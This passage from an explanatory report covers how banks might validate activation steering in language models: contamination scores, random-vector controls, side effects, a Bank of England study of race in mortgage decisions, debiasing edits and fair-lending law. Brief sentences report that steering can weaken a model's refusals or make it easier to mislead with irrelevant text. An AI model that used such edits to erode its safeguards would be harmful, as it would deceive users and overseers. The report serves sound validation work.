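The researchers also propose a measure called contamination to warn of bad settings. Each feature gets a score, s, from 0 to 1 for how specific it is to the target topic. To calculate contamination, they multiply each feature's activation after steering by (1 − s) and average the results over all tokens and features, so it rises when unrelated features are active. Contamination was 0.27 in a successful run on medical text and 1.03 in the failed legal run. A high value can mean that the steering is either too weak or too strong, so an engineer also has to read the output.

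Measuring contamination would not reveal every off-target effect. A bank would also need to test the steered model on news that has little to do with credit, such as a product launch or a new chief executive, and on any other task that copy of the model performs. Tatsat and Shater warn that steering can have unintended trade-offs, but they report no tests for them.

### Monitoring

The paper contains no plan for monitoring the steered classifier, though the analysts warn that models trained on past data may perform poorly on new financial products and changing risks. Each month, a bank could have people label 200 new sentences, then test the classifier on them with and without steering. With 200 sentences, the margin of error on an accuracy of 67% is about 6.5 points either way, so the bank would notice a large drop but could miss a slow decline for months. The bank could also log how active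 feature 471 is before steering, much as the analysts did with their finance features. A change from its usual activity would suggest that the news, or the way journalists write it, had changed.

Tatsat was still presenting the credit-risk test, joint work with Shater, at a conference in April 2026, according to notes by Oren Bochman, who attended. The limitations listed in the talk included that the field is at an early stage, that these methods are difficult to use on closed commercial models, and that choosing features and thresholds takes judgement. Bochman's notes contain no new comparison with a prompt or a classifier.

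### A draft validation record

The draft below takes most of its headings from SR 26-2, although the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative AI from that guidance.

| Field | What the experiment supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort sentences about companies by what they imply for financial health and debt repayment | BLANK: the business decision that would use the ratings |
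| Model | Gemma-2B, weights unchanged | BLANK: base or instruction-tuned version |
| Edit | Feature 471 turned up, from an SAE with 16,384 features | BLANK: layer, coefficient, token positions |
| Evidence for the label | The steered model's own definition of "X" | BLANK: independent check of the label |
| Main assumption | Steering a credit-risk feature improves classification | BLANK: test against random vectors and neutral class names |
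| Data | Sentences with human labels, at least 1,423 of them very positive | BLANK: source, dates, number of annotators, agreement between them |
| Developmental testing | Very positive sentences rated correctly: 654 before, 953 after. Neutral sentences rated somewhat positive: 132 before, 36 after | BLANK: how the analysts chose the feature and the coefficient |
| Out-of-sample testing | BLANK | Results on held-out sentences and on a later period |
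| Benchmarking | Unsteered model with a general prompt | BLANK: credit-specific prompt, simple classifier |
| Outcomes analysis | BLANK | Comparison with downgrades, defaults or missed payments |
| Off-target effects | General warning only | BLANK: results on other news and other tasks |
| Ongoing monitoring | BLANK | Measures, frequency, and a threshold for switching the steering off |
| Limitations | Methods hard to scale to large models; markets and rules change; a feature's exact influence on a decision may stay unclear | BLANK: limits on the use of this classifier |

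Tatsat and Shater wrote a research paper rather than a validation file, so the missing tests and analysis are unsurprising. Many would take little work to add. Gemma-2B is small and the labelled sentences already exist, so an engineer could probably run the prompt comparison, the random-vector test and a held-out test within a few days. Outcomes analysis would take longer because it requires matching each sentence to what later happened to the company.

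The bank should try a credit-specific prompt before steering. If telling the model to judge each sentence from a lender's perspective also raises the figure from 46% to 67%, the bank can record that instruction in plain English and has little reason to steer.

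## Tests of whether a steering vector does what its label says

A bank's validator who receives a steering vector labelled "refer difficult mortgage questions to an adviser" needs evidence that the vector causes referrals, changes little else, and will also work on next month's questions. The Barclays analysts' credit-risk test covered only part of the first point. Other researchers have tested all three more thoroughly, and vectors that look successful at first often fail at least one test.

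### What a label describes

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) showed that an SAE feature's label, which usually comes from the passages that activate the feature, can be a poor guide to the effect of turning the feature up. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" activated on discussions of gender bias, but raising its steering coefficient from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigration changed that share by 4%.

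*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested one such label across a range of coefficients. The label, "AI self-disclaimer", belonged to a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model denied having thoughts or emotions. The researchers collected 96 answers at each coefficient to questions such as "Are you sentient?"

| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
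|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, although its label implied that they should stay at least as common. At +500, the model also began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Most of those answers were repetitive, but a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, with text that stayed fluent. Turning that feature down to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, as the label would suggest, but it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. A validator who counted only disclaimers would have missed the change to "we".

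Nobody knows how common such labels are. The researchers screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features for similar switches and found no other convincing case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the coefficients where one might appear. They also found that the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, detected no failures at some settings where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. A bank should also measure word variety and have someone read a sample of the text.

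Better labels are possible. *Steering LLMs?* matched features to the topic tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way generally steered the model towards the tagged topic, even when the researchers did not check each feature's effect on the output first.

A direction that detects a concept well may still steer badly. In the AxBench tests by Wu and colleagues, probes scored 0.94 at detecting concepts in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but steering with the same directions scored 0.10 out of 2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tests features ranked by how differently they respond to two sets of examples. Some groups that included randomly chosen lower-ranked features steered better than the top 100.

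### Whether another vector would do the same

A strong enough push in almost any direction can change a model's answers, so a change in the behaviour named in the label does not show that the vector's particular direction caused it. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) call this missing evidence "attribution specificity". They preregistered their tests, fixing the pass marks, or gates, before seeing the results.

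Their main test used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They made it from pairs of examples, as for the mortgage assistant, and measured how far it shifted the model towards the desired answer on 128 questions. They compared it with 960 other directions, 320 from each of three groups. The first group was random, and the second consisted of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. For the third, they reused the original pairs but chose at random which example in each pair counted as the good one.

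Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers adjusted each vector's coefficient until all the vectors changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They set the coefficients without looking at the test questions, so they could not tune them to favour their own vector.

To pass the complete gate, the vector had to beat all three groups on both its average effect and its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. The second requirement matters because a vector can have a good average effect even if steering backfires on some questions.

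| | Random directions | Main activation directions | Coin-flip directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison vectors with at least as large an average effect | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Adjusted p-value (pass mark: below 0.01) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Gate for average effect | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gate for lowest effects | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The vector failed the complete gate. On at least seven questions, it moved the model away from the desired answer by 1.5 points or more, compared with an average gain of 4.2 points. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass the gate for lowest effects, so they treat the result as a failure to prove specificity rather than proof that the vector doesn't work.

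The coin-flip result is also less damning than it looks. Suppose every pair of prompts for the mortgage assistant differed by exactly (2, 1). Coin flips would turn some of these differences into (−2, −1). Unless the differences cancelled out completely, averaging them and scaling the result back to full length would give either the original vector or its exact opposite, so the comparison vector would be useless as a control.

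Luo and colleagues call this problem alignment leakage. They measure it with the cosine between each comparison vector and the original, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The spread of these cosines, their standard deviation, is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the average difference scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square. If all the pairs differ in the same direction, A is 1. In the Qwen test, the formula gave 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.01 for random directions. A quarter of the coin-flip vectors had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close to being copies of it. The researchers worked this out after the main test and left the failed verdict in place. Collecting more pairs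 would not by itself solve the problem, because A depends on how closely the pairs agree rather than on how many there are.

The 960 comparisons also show that quite different vectors can produce much of the same effect. Random directions produced 26% of the original vector's effect on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the original produced 73%. A bank with results like these could claim that its vector works much better than a random one, but not that it had found the only direction that controls the behaviour.

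The complete gate is hard to pass, but vectors for switching from English to French passed it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for reducing toxic language passed it in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held up under a further check that allowed for a slight violation of the test's statistical assumptions.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether their vectors made models correct mistakes or just contradict people. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was right and one in which the user was wrong. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a developer would naturally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. A referral vector needs a similar test, with easy questions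 that the assistant should answer itself rather than refer.

### Side effects

In Anthropic's study, turning up the gender bias feature also raised the model's age bias score by 13%. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed reasonably stable for steering coefficients between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Wu and colleagues later found that, with every steering method they tried, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions.

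An overall score can hide damage to unrelated outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained models and in fine-tuned ones, which are closer to what a bank would use. Steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the overall score did not reveal.

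Several vectors together can also do harm that none does alone. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, turning down any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but turning down all three sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random vectors that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. A bank that applies two or three vectors to the same copy of a model therefore has to test them together.

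Testing every candidate feature takes a lot of compute, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which ones would steer consistently and with few side effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's output in the same direction across different texts, with a maximum of 1. Collateral is the number of other features that change in later layers, relative to the size of the effect. The predictions used information available without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and which words it directly promotes.

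The predicted number of other features disturbed correlated with the measured number, with rank correlations that ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama. Duan then ranked features that had not been used to fit the predictions and, on new text, steered those with the best and worst predictions.

| Model | Stability, best vs worst predicted | Collateral, best vs worst predicted | Clear improvement |
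|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 | 0.43 vs 0.45 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 | 0.21 vs 0.28 | Collateral |

In Llama, the largest of the four models, the features with the best predictions caused about a quarter less collateral change. The predictions would help in deciding which features to test first, but the features would still need testing. Stability in Llama and Gemma was low even for the features with the best predictions, so the same edit had quite different effects on different texts. The most informative predictor also varied between models, so a bank would have to refit the method for its own model. Duan counted changes inside the model, which don't necessarily make answers to customers worse.

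In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) measured side effects in models' answers at three levels: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survived unusual or hostile inputs. In one experiment they steered models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. The steering worked, and the models stayed fluent and still answered correctly without a document, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant text. A mortgage assistant with this fault might quote the fee for a different loan whose terms were also in the file. The first two levels would not have caught this fault, and none of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed included the third. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that vectors built for harmless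 purposes can weaken a model's refusals.

### New inputs

A vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to examine these differences one example at a time. Some concepts could not be steered at all, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. The cause was often a bias towards particular words or answer positions, and cleaning up the training examples did not remove it. Vectors also carried over less well to new settings when they pushed a model towards something it doesn't normally do, which is usually why a bank would want to use one.

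Later research has looked for warning signs in the examples that engineers use to build a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined how closely the pairs of examples agree on a direction, and how well that direction separates examples that show the behaviour from those that don't. Engineers can measure both before steering the model. The paper describes it as a long-term goal to predict whether a behaviour can be steered from its description alone, so for now a bank has to test each one.

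Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 1,024 factual claims that they had not used to build them. The shift towards the correct answer held up in Qwen3-14B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Gemma-3-27B shifted away from the correct answer. None of the three models reliably gave more correct answers. In Qwen, the vector strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer but didn't change its choice often enough to matter. A bank should therefore count changed decisions in its own tests, because a customer gains nothing if the assistant becomes slightly more likely to refer them but still doesn't.

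Results also depend on the test's format. When the models answered in their own words and three people rated the answers, steering made DeepSeek give mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often. Qwen, the only model to pass any of the scored versions of the same test, improved by less than 2 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence of how steering will affect an assistant that writes free text to customers.

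Many developers use another language model to grade free text because it is much cheaper than paying people. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach 0.80 on a measure of agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, but it reached 0.56. *Steering LLMs?* reports a similar problem with the judge in AxBench, which sometimes gave a zero for topic to passages that were plainly on topic. A bank that wants to use an automatic judge should first have people grade a few hundred of the same answers.

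### A test protocol

The table applies these findings to the mortgage assistant. Before running anything, the bank should write down its pass marks and set aside the questions for the held-out test.

| Test | What the bank runs | What a pass would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-response curve | The same questions at about nine coefficients, from negative to positive, with a count of referrals and a check of the text at each | Referrals rise and fall with the vector, and the text stays normal within a known range |
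| Random-vector control | About 300 random vectors, each adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real one | The effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on the size of the disturbance |
| Mirrored questions | Easy questions that the assistant should answer itself | The vector does not simply refer everyone |
| Held-out set | Later questions that nobody used to build or tune the vector | The effect extends to new questions of a similar kind |
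| Capability regression suite | General knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and every other task that copy of the model performs, with and without the vector | Any loss on these tasks is smaller than the bank's limit |
| Safety regression suite | Requests the assistant must refuse, misleading or irrelevant documents, and matched customers who differ only in a protected trait such as race | Safeguards hold up on the cases tested |

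The dose-response curve should come first because it takes few resources to measure and can make the other tests unnecessary. This happens if referrals don't increase with the steering coefficient, or increase only where the text becomes incoherent.

For the random-vector control, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random vectors and k is the number that do at least as well as the real one. With 320 random vectors and a pass mark of 1%, at most two can match it, since k = 2 gives 0.9% and k = 3 gives 1.2%. If the bank adds other comparison groups, it has to correct for the extra chances of a lucky result. Luo and colleagues started with 100 vectors in each of three groups and realised that even a perfect score could not pass after this correction.

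The safety suite has to be large because the failures it tests for are rare. If the assistant correctly refuses all of 300 forbidden requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 such requests a year would fail about 100 times.

The bank should also put an ordinary written instruction through the same tests, because prompting outscored steering in AxBench. Prompting averaged 0.89 out of 2, against 0.24 for a difference of averages and 0.17 for SAE features. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues trained on labelled examples, reached 0.54. The improved SAE features in *Steering LLMs?* came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.62. But in preliminary tests on political questions, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects comparable to those of feature steering.

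A pass applies only to the model, layer, vector and coefficient that the bank tested. Luo and colleagues got different results for the same behaviour in Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, so a bank that moves its assistant to another model should build a new vector and repeat every test.

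## The Bank of England mortgage experiment: race in a model's internals

A validator can also steer a model temporarily to look for hidden problems. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, did this with mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. The model they tested approved applicants with Black and White names at almost the same rate, but its decisions changed when they amplified the difference between its internal representations of the two groups. They concluded that checking a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is safe to use. Their paper is a preliminary draft from May 2026, and its views are their own, not the Bank's.

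### Equal decisions

The researchers invented 1,500 pairs of US mortgage applications and gave them to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each application listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black names or a list of 15 typically White ones. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny, and the researchers used the gap between its scores for the two letters as its decision margin.

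The model approved applications more often as credit scores rose, so it was using the financial details. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, a split easily explained by chance (p = 0.83). The decision margins didn't differ significantly either. For this prompt and these names, the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points.

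### A difference that grows across the layers

Tripathy and Buckmann compared the activations at the last token of each application, where the model produces its decision. They subtracted the White-name activation from the Black-name activation in each pair, then averaged the differences.

The length of this difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers think the model amplifies information about race through most of its layers and suppresses it just before answering.

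The vector grew roughly in proportion to the activations as a whole. It was about 1% of the length of a typical activation at layer 24, and still about 1% at layer 46, where it was longest. The drop in its length at the end may also be a matter of scale, because the Hugging Face software that the researchers used normally returns a model's final activations after rescaling them. Despite the drop, paired activations were slightly less alike in the last layer than before it.

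### Steering the decisions

The researchers tested steering on 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. At layers 18 to 24, moving the activations for White-name applications towards the Black-name average with a coefficient of 40 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering had much less effect in early or late layers, or when it moved the activations for Black-name applications towards the White-name average. Few denials became approvals in either group.

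Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a directional bias that an output test would miss. A simpler explanation may be that the model denied about two thirds of these applications, and many of the denials were far from the threshold. If a typical approval has a margin of +1 and a typical denial −4, a push of 2 towards denial flips the approval, but the same push towards approval doesn't flip the denial. Counting flipped decisions can't distinguish this from a real bias, but measuring the change in margin under each kind of steering could.

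### Forty times the natural difference

The researchers calculated the vector as the average change in the activation when the name on an application changes, so a coefficient of 40 moves the activation forty times as far as an average name change. One unit of the vector is about 1% of the activation's length, which makes the edit roughly 40%. In the paired applications, where the average change was one unit, almost no decisions changed, and those that did went both ways about equally.

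Two studies of how the larger Gemma-3-27B expresses confidence used edits much smaller than 40% of the activation's length. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used edits of 1.5% to 6%, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) mainly used 6% and 15%. The second study also compared activations at the same position across different questions and found that the cosine between two of them was nearly always 0.998 or higher. The cosine between the original and edited activations stayed within that range for 6% edits and fell slightly below it, to 0.992 to 0.995, for 15% edits. A 40% edit at right angles to the activation would give about 0.93, far outside the normal range unless activations vary much more in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-27B.

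*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that some unnatural activations are harmless because the model's later layers ignore the unusual part. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and these can produce exactly the answer the researcher expected. The experiment then appears to confirm a theory about the model when it has only shown how the model behaves under abnormal conditions.

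Size alone doesn't prove that this happened at the Bank. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they would know which edits relied on them. On a test involving pronouns, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than other successful edits. Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual neurons behaving abnormally. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar test that used an optimised search for edits. These findings are only mildly reassuring for the mortgage result, because the difference vectors in Liu and Chen's benchmark had coefficients of at most 5.

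The flipped decisions therefore fit several accounts of race's role in the unedited model. Race may have a tiny influence. If one unit lowers the margin by 0.05, changing a name will almost never change a decision, but 40 units lower the margin by 2 and could reverse many approvals. Or the model may cancel the signal at its normal strength, as Tripathy and Buckmann believe, and the edit makes the signal too strong to cancel. The edit may also trigger a pathway that plays no part in ordinary decisions.

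The smallest nonzero coefficient in the experiment was 5. Measuring the margin at 1, 2 and 3 would help, since a steady decline from the smallest coefficients would suggest a weak natural influence. Ablating the direction while the model processes ordinary applications would test more directly whether it uses the signal at its natural size. The experiment proves that steering along this direction can change the model's decisions, but not that race affects them in normal use.

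### The cross-layer test and the placebo

Steering in late layers had little effect, even though the difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late vectors were only noise, the researchers took them from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every White-name approval with a coefficient of only 10. They concluded that the late layers still carry a signal about race relevant to the decision.

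But a late vector is also much longer, and the steering formula adds each vector at its original length. Applying a coefficient of 10 to a vector of length 1,200 adds a vector of length 12,000. A coefficient of 40 at layer 24 would match that if the layer's vector had a length of 300, and the researchers say the difference begins to grow at that layer. The late vector may have needed a smaller coefficient simply because it was longer. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show whether this was the reason.

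The placebo test has a similar weakness. The researchers built new vectors from pairs in which both names were typically White or both typically Black. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals, which is good evidence that the original vector reflects a difference between the two lists of names and not just the effect of swapping one name for another. But the shorter vectors also changed the model's activations less at every coefficient, so the test can't show whether a different vector of the original length would also have flipped approvals.

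One comparison does use an edit of the same size. Tripathy and Buckmann report that subtracting the original vector instead of adding it, and doing so for the other group, had much less effect. So not every 40% edit turns all approvals into denials. But this tests only one alternative direction, while the random-vector control described in the previous section would test several hundred. Even a perfect control would leave some doubt about whether the vector represents race, because names also carry information about age and social class.

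### Other models and the missing race feature

The researchers repeated the main tests on two other open-weight models.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by name | Almost equal | Similar | Similar |
| Difference vector | Grows, then drops sharply in the last layer | Grows, then drops less sharply | Grows |
| Layers most sensitive to steering | Middle | Later | No reliable result |
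| Decisions that steering changed most | Approvals with White names | Decisions with Black names | No reliable result |

In Llama, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half at the sensitive layers. The model was largely no longer choosing between approval and denial, so its flipped decisions mean little. The opposite asymmetry in Qwen is harder to interpret. The two models may have learned different associations between race and credit, or their approvals and denials may have been positioned differently relative to the threshold.

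The researchers also searched for race in Gemma's SAE features at four layers. They ranked features by how strongly each one varied with the racial group associated with the name, after allowing for credit score, income and the other details. None of the top features had a recognisably racial meaning. Race may be spread across many features, or an SAE with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. A bank therefore could not conclude that the model does not use race just because no feature label mentions it.

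### What an auditor could ask for

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require vendors to inject vectors for race, gender and age at sensitive layers and show that decisions don't change systematically. They also found that adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning could produce biased decisions, which supports their concern that equal outputs under one prompt may not last. But a steering audit needs a maximum coefficient, because otherwise an auditor could keep raising it until a vendor whose model is fair in normal use fails.

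Better output tests may also find problems that a test with names misses. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They gave four small models each application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's income level and minority percentage and once with those of a nearby, mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income. Three of the models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the denial rate was 54.7% for the original version and 34.0% for the altered one.

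That gap came from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that had treated Black and White names alike in the Bank of England test. The two tests differ in important ways. Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores to include, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and they didn't use the models' own chat formats. Still, a validator would have found this problem without examining the model's internals. It makes sense to test names, neighbourhoods and other proxies first, then use internal tests to investigate any gaps.

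### Removing the signal

If a model treats groups differently, an engineer could try to remove the difference by editing the model's internal activations. Telling a model to ignore demographics is unreliable. In the neighbourhood test, that instruction cut the average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 4.1 to 4.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The affine editing with which Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps in hiring decisions to below 2.5% avoids much of the dose problem. With u as the race or gender direction scaled to length one, the edit is

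h' = h − (h·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Every applicant ends up with the same amount, b, of that direction. For an average applicant, the edit covers only half the distance between the groups, so a natural difference of 1% would need a correction of about half a percent at that layer.

The edit also worked on real résumés, although Karvonen and Marks had found its directions using short, invented scenarios. They applied it at every layer of the models. It even reduced differences that arose when résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. Gemma-3-12B, the model in the Bank of England experiment, lost the most general knowledge.

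Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan had less success with smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They searched for a group of directions that carried race and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average. This reduced bias in Google's Gemma 2B by 37% to 57% across university admissions and hiring tasks. The group had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, far more than the single direction per attribute in the later work. Changing the prompt's format could make the correction fail, so a bank that rewords its underwriting prompt would need to test it again.

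No independent team appears to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's experiment. *DSO* (2025) reports that a different steering method, trained specifically to reduce bias, lowered gender bias in models that judge people from photographs. The method has a setting that trades bias against accuracy. A correction may also become outdated as a model's bias changes. In an audit of 14 models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 in 2024, with no gap in 2026. A vector that pushed the 2023 model towards Black applicants would have increased the 2024 model's bias. Midpoint editing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours.

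Tripathy and Buckmann did not try to remove race from their mortgage model, and its decisions showed no racial gap. A bank worried that names signal race could leave them out of the prompt. Editing the model's activations is more useful when the signal comes from text the model needs to read, such as an applicant's employment history.

### Does removing race count as using it?

An engineer has to sort examples by race or gender to build such an edit. A lender using it would then change its credit decisions with a tool built from characteristics it must legally disregard.

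The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of such a characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. For example, a bank that refuses all mortgages under $150,000 might turn away far more Black applicants than White ones without considering race.

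Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact for almost fifty years under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Bureau argues that the Act lacks the effects language found in other discrimination laws and that the old regulation relied solely on legislative history, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* explains. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counters in *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years.

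Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, include two firms that help lenders check for discrimination. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed another on 29 October. No court appears to have blocked the rule so far.

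Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans and the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under it. State laws also still apply. The CFPB's rule has more effect on credit cards, car finance and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026). A lender therefore has a stronger federal reason to correct an unintended racial gap in its mortgage model than in its credit card model.

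The objection to an internal correction is that the lender knowingly changes people's outcomes because of race. The formula measures how much of the race direction each applicant's activation contains, which comes close to guessing the applicant's race. The gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests favoured Black and female candidates, so some of those candidates would lose an interview if the gaps were closed. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the association argues similarly in its lawsuit that disparate-impact rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

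The argument for the edit is that it stops race from affecting the decision, much as deleting a name does. It applies the same formula to everyone, needs no record of any applicant's race, and leaves every applicant with the same value along the direction. Engineers use racial labels to build and test it, but a lender also needs such labels to find out whether its model discriminates. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) documents how lenders were working to reduce discrimination in their credit models before the rule changed.

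No US court appears to have ruled on this kind of edit. The defence seems much stronger for midpoint editing than for adding a vector that raises one group's approval rate until the totals match. Adding that vector would deliberately favour one group. The April rule also restricts credit programmes that target customers by race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*.

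Good record-keeping could increase the legal risk. A validator would want the file to name the race direction, include the labelled examples and count the decisions that changed in each group. But the CFPB has told Congress that its fair lending work now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and an examiner could read a file labelled "race vector" as such evidence. A lender would be wise to involve its lawyers before an engineer builds the vector, and to record the unedited model's racial gap alongside the edit, so that the file shows what the lender was trying to correct.

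## The credit denial notice: can an internal intervention supply the reasons?

A US lender that refuses an application has to tell the applicant why, even if a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send a notice. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

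If a lender uses a language model to approve or deny applications, the lender has to work out the reasons for each denial. One method is ablation, in which an engineer removes a concept such as debt from the model's activations. If the model then moves towards approval, debt was probably a reason for the denial. Ablation can produce useful evidence, but its simplest version can lead the lender to the wrong reasons, and changing the application itself is often easier and gives clearer results.

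### What counts as a reason

The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the Bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The notice needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must give the actual reasons, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

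The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The first compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of residence, where those people average 35, and 40 points for income, where they average 45. The applicant is 15 points short on residence and 5 short on income, so residence comes first. The second method uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

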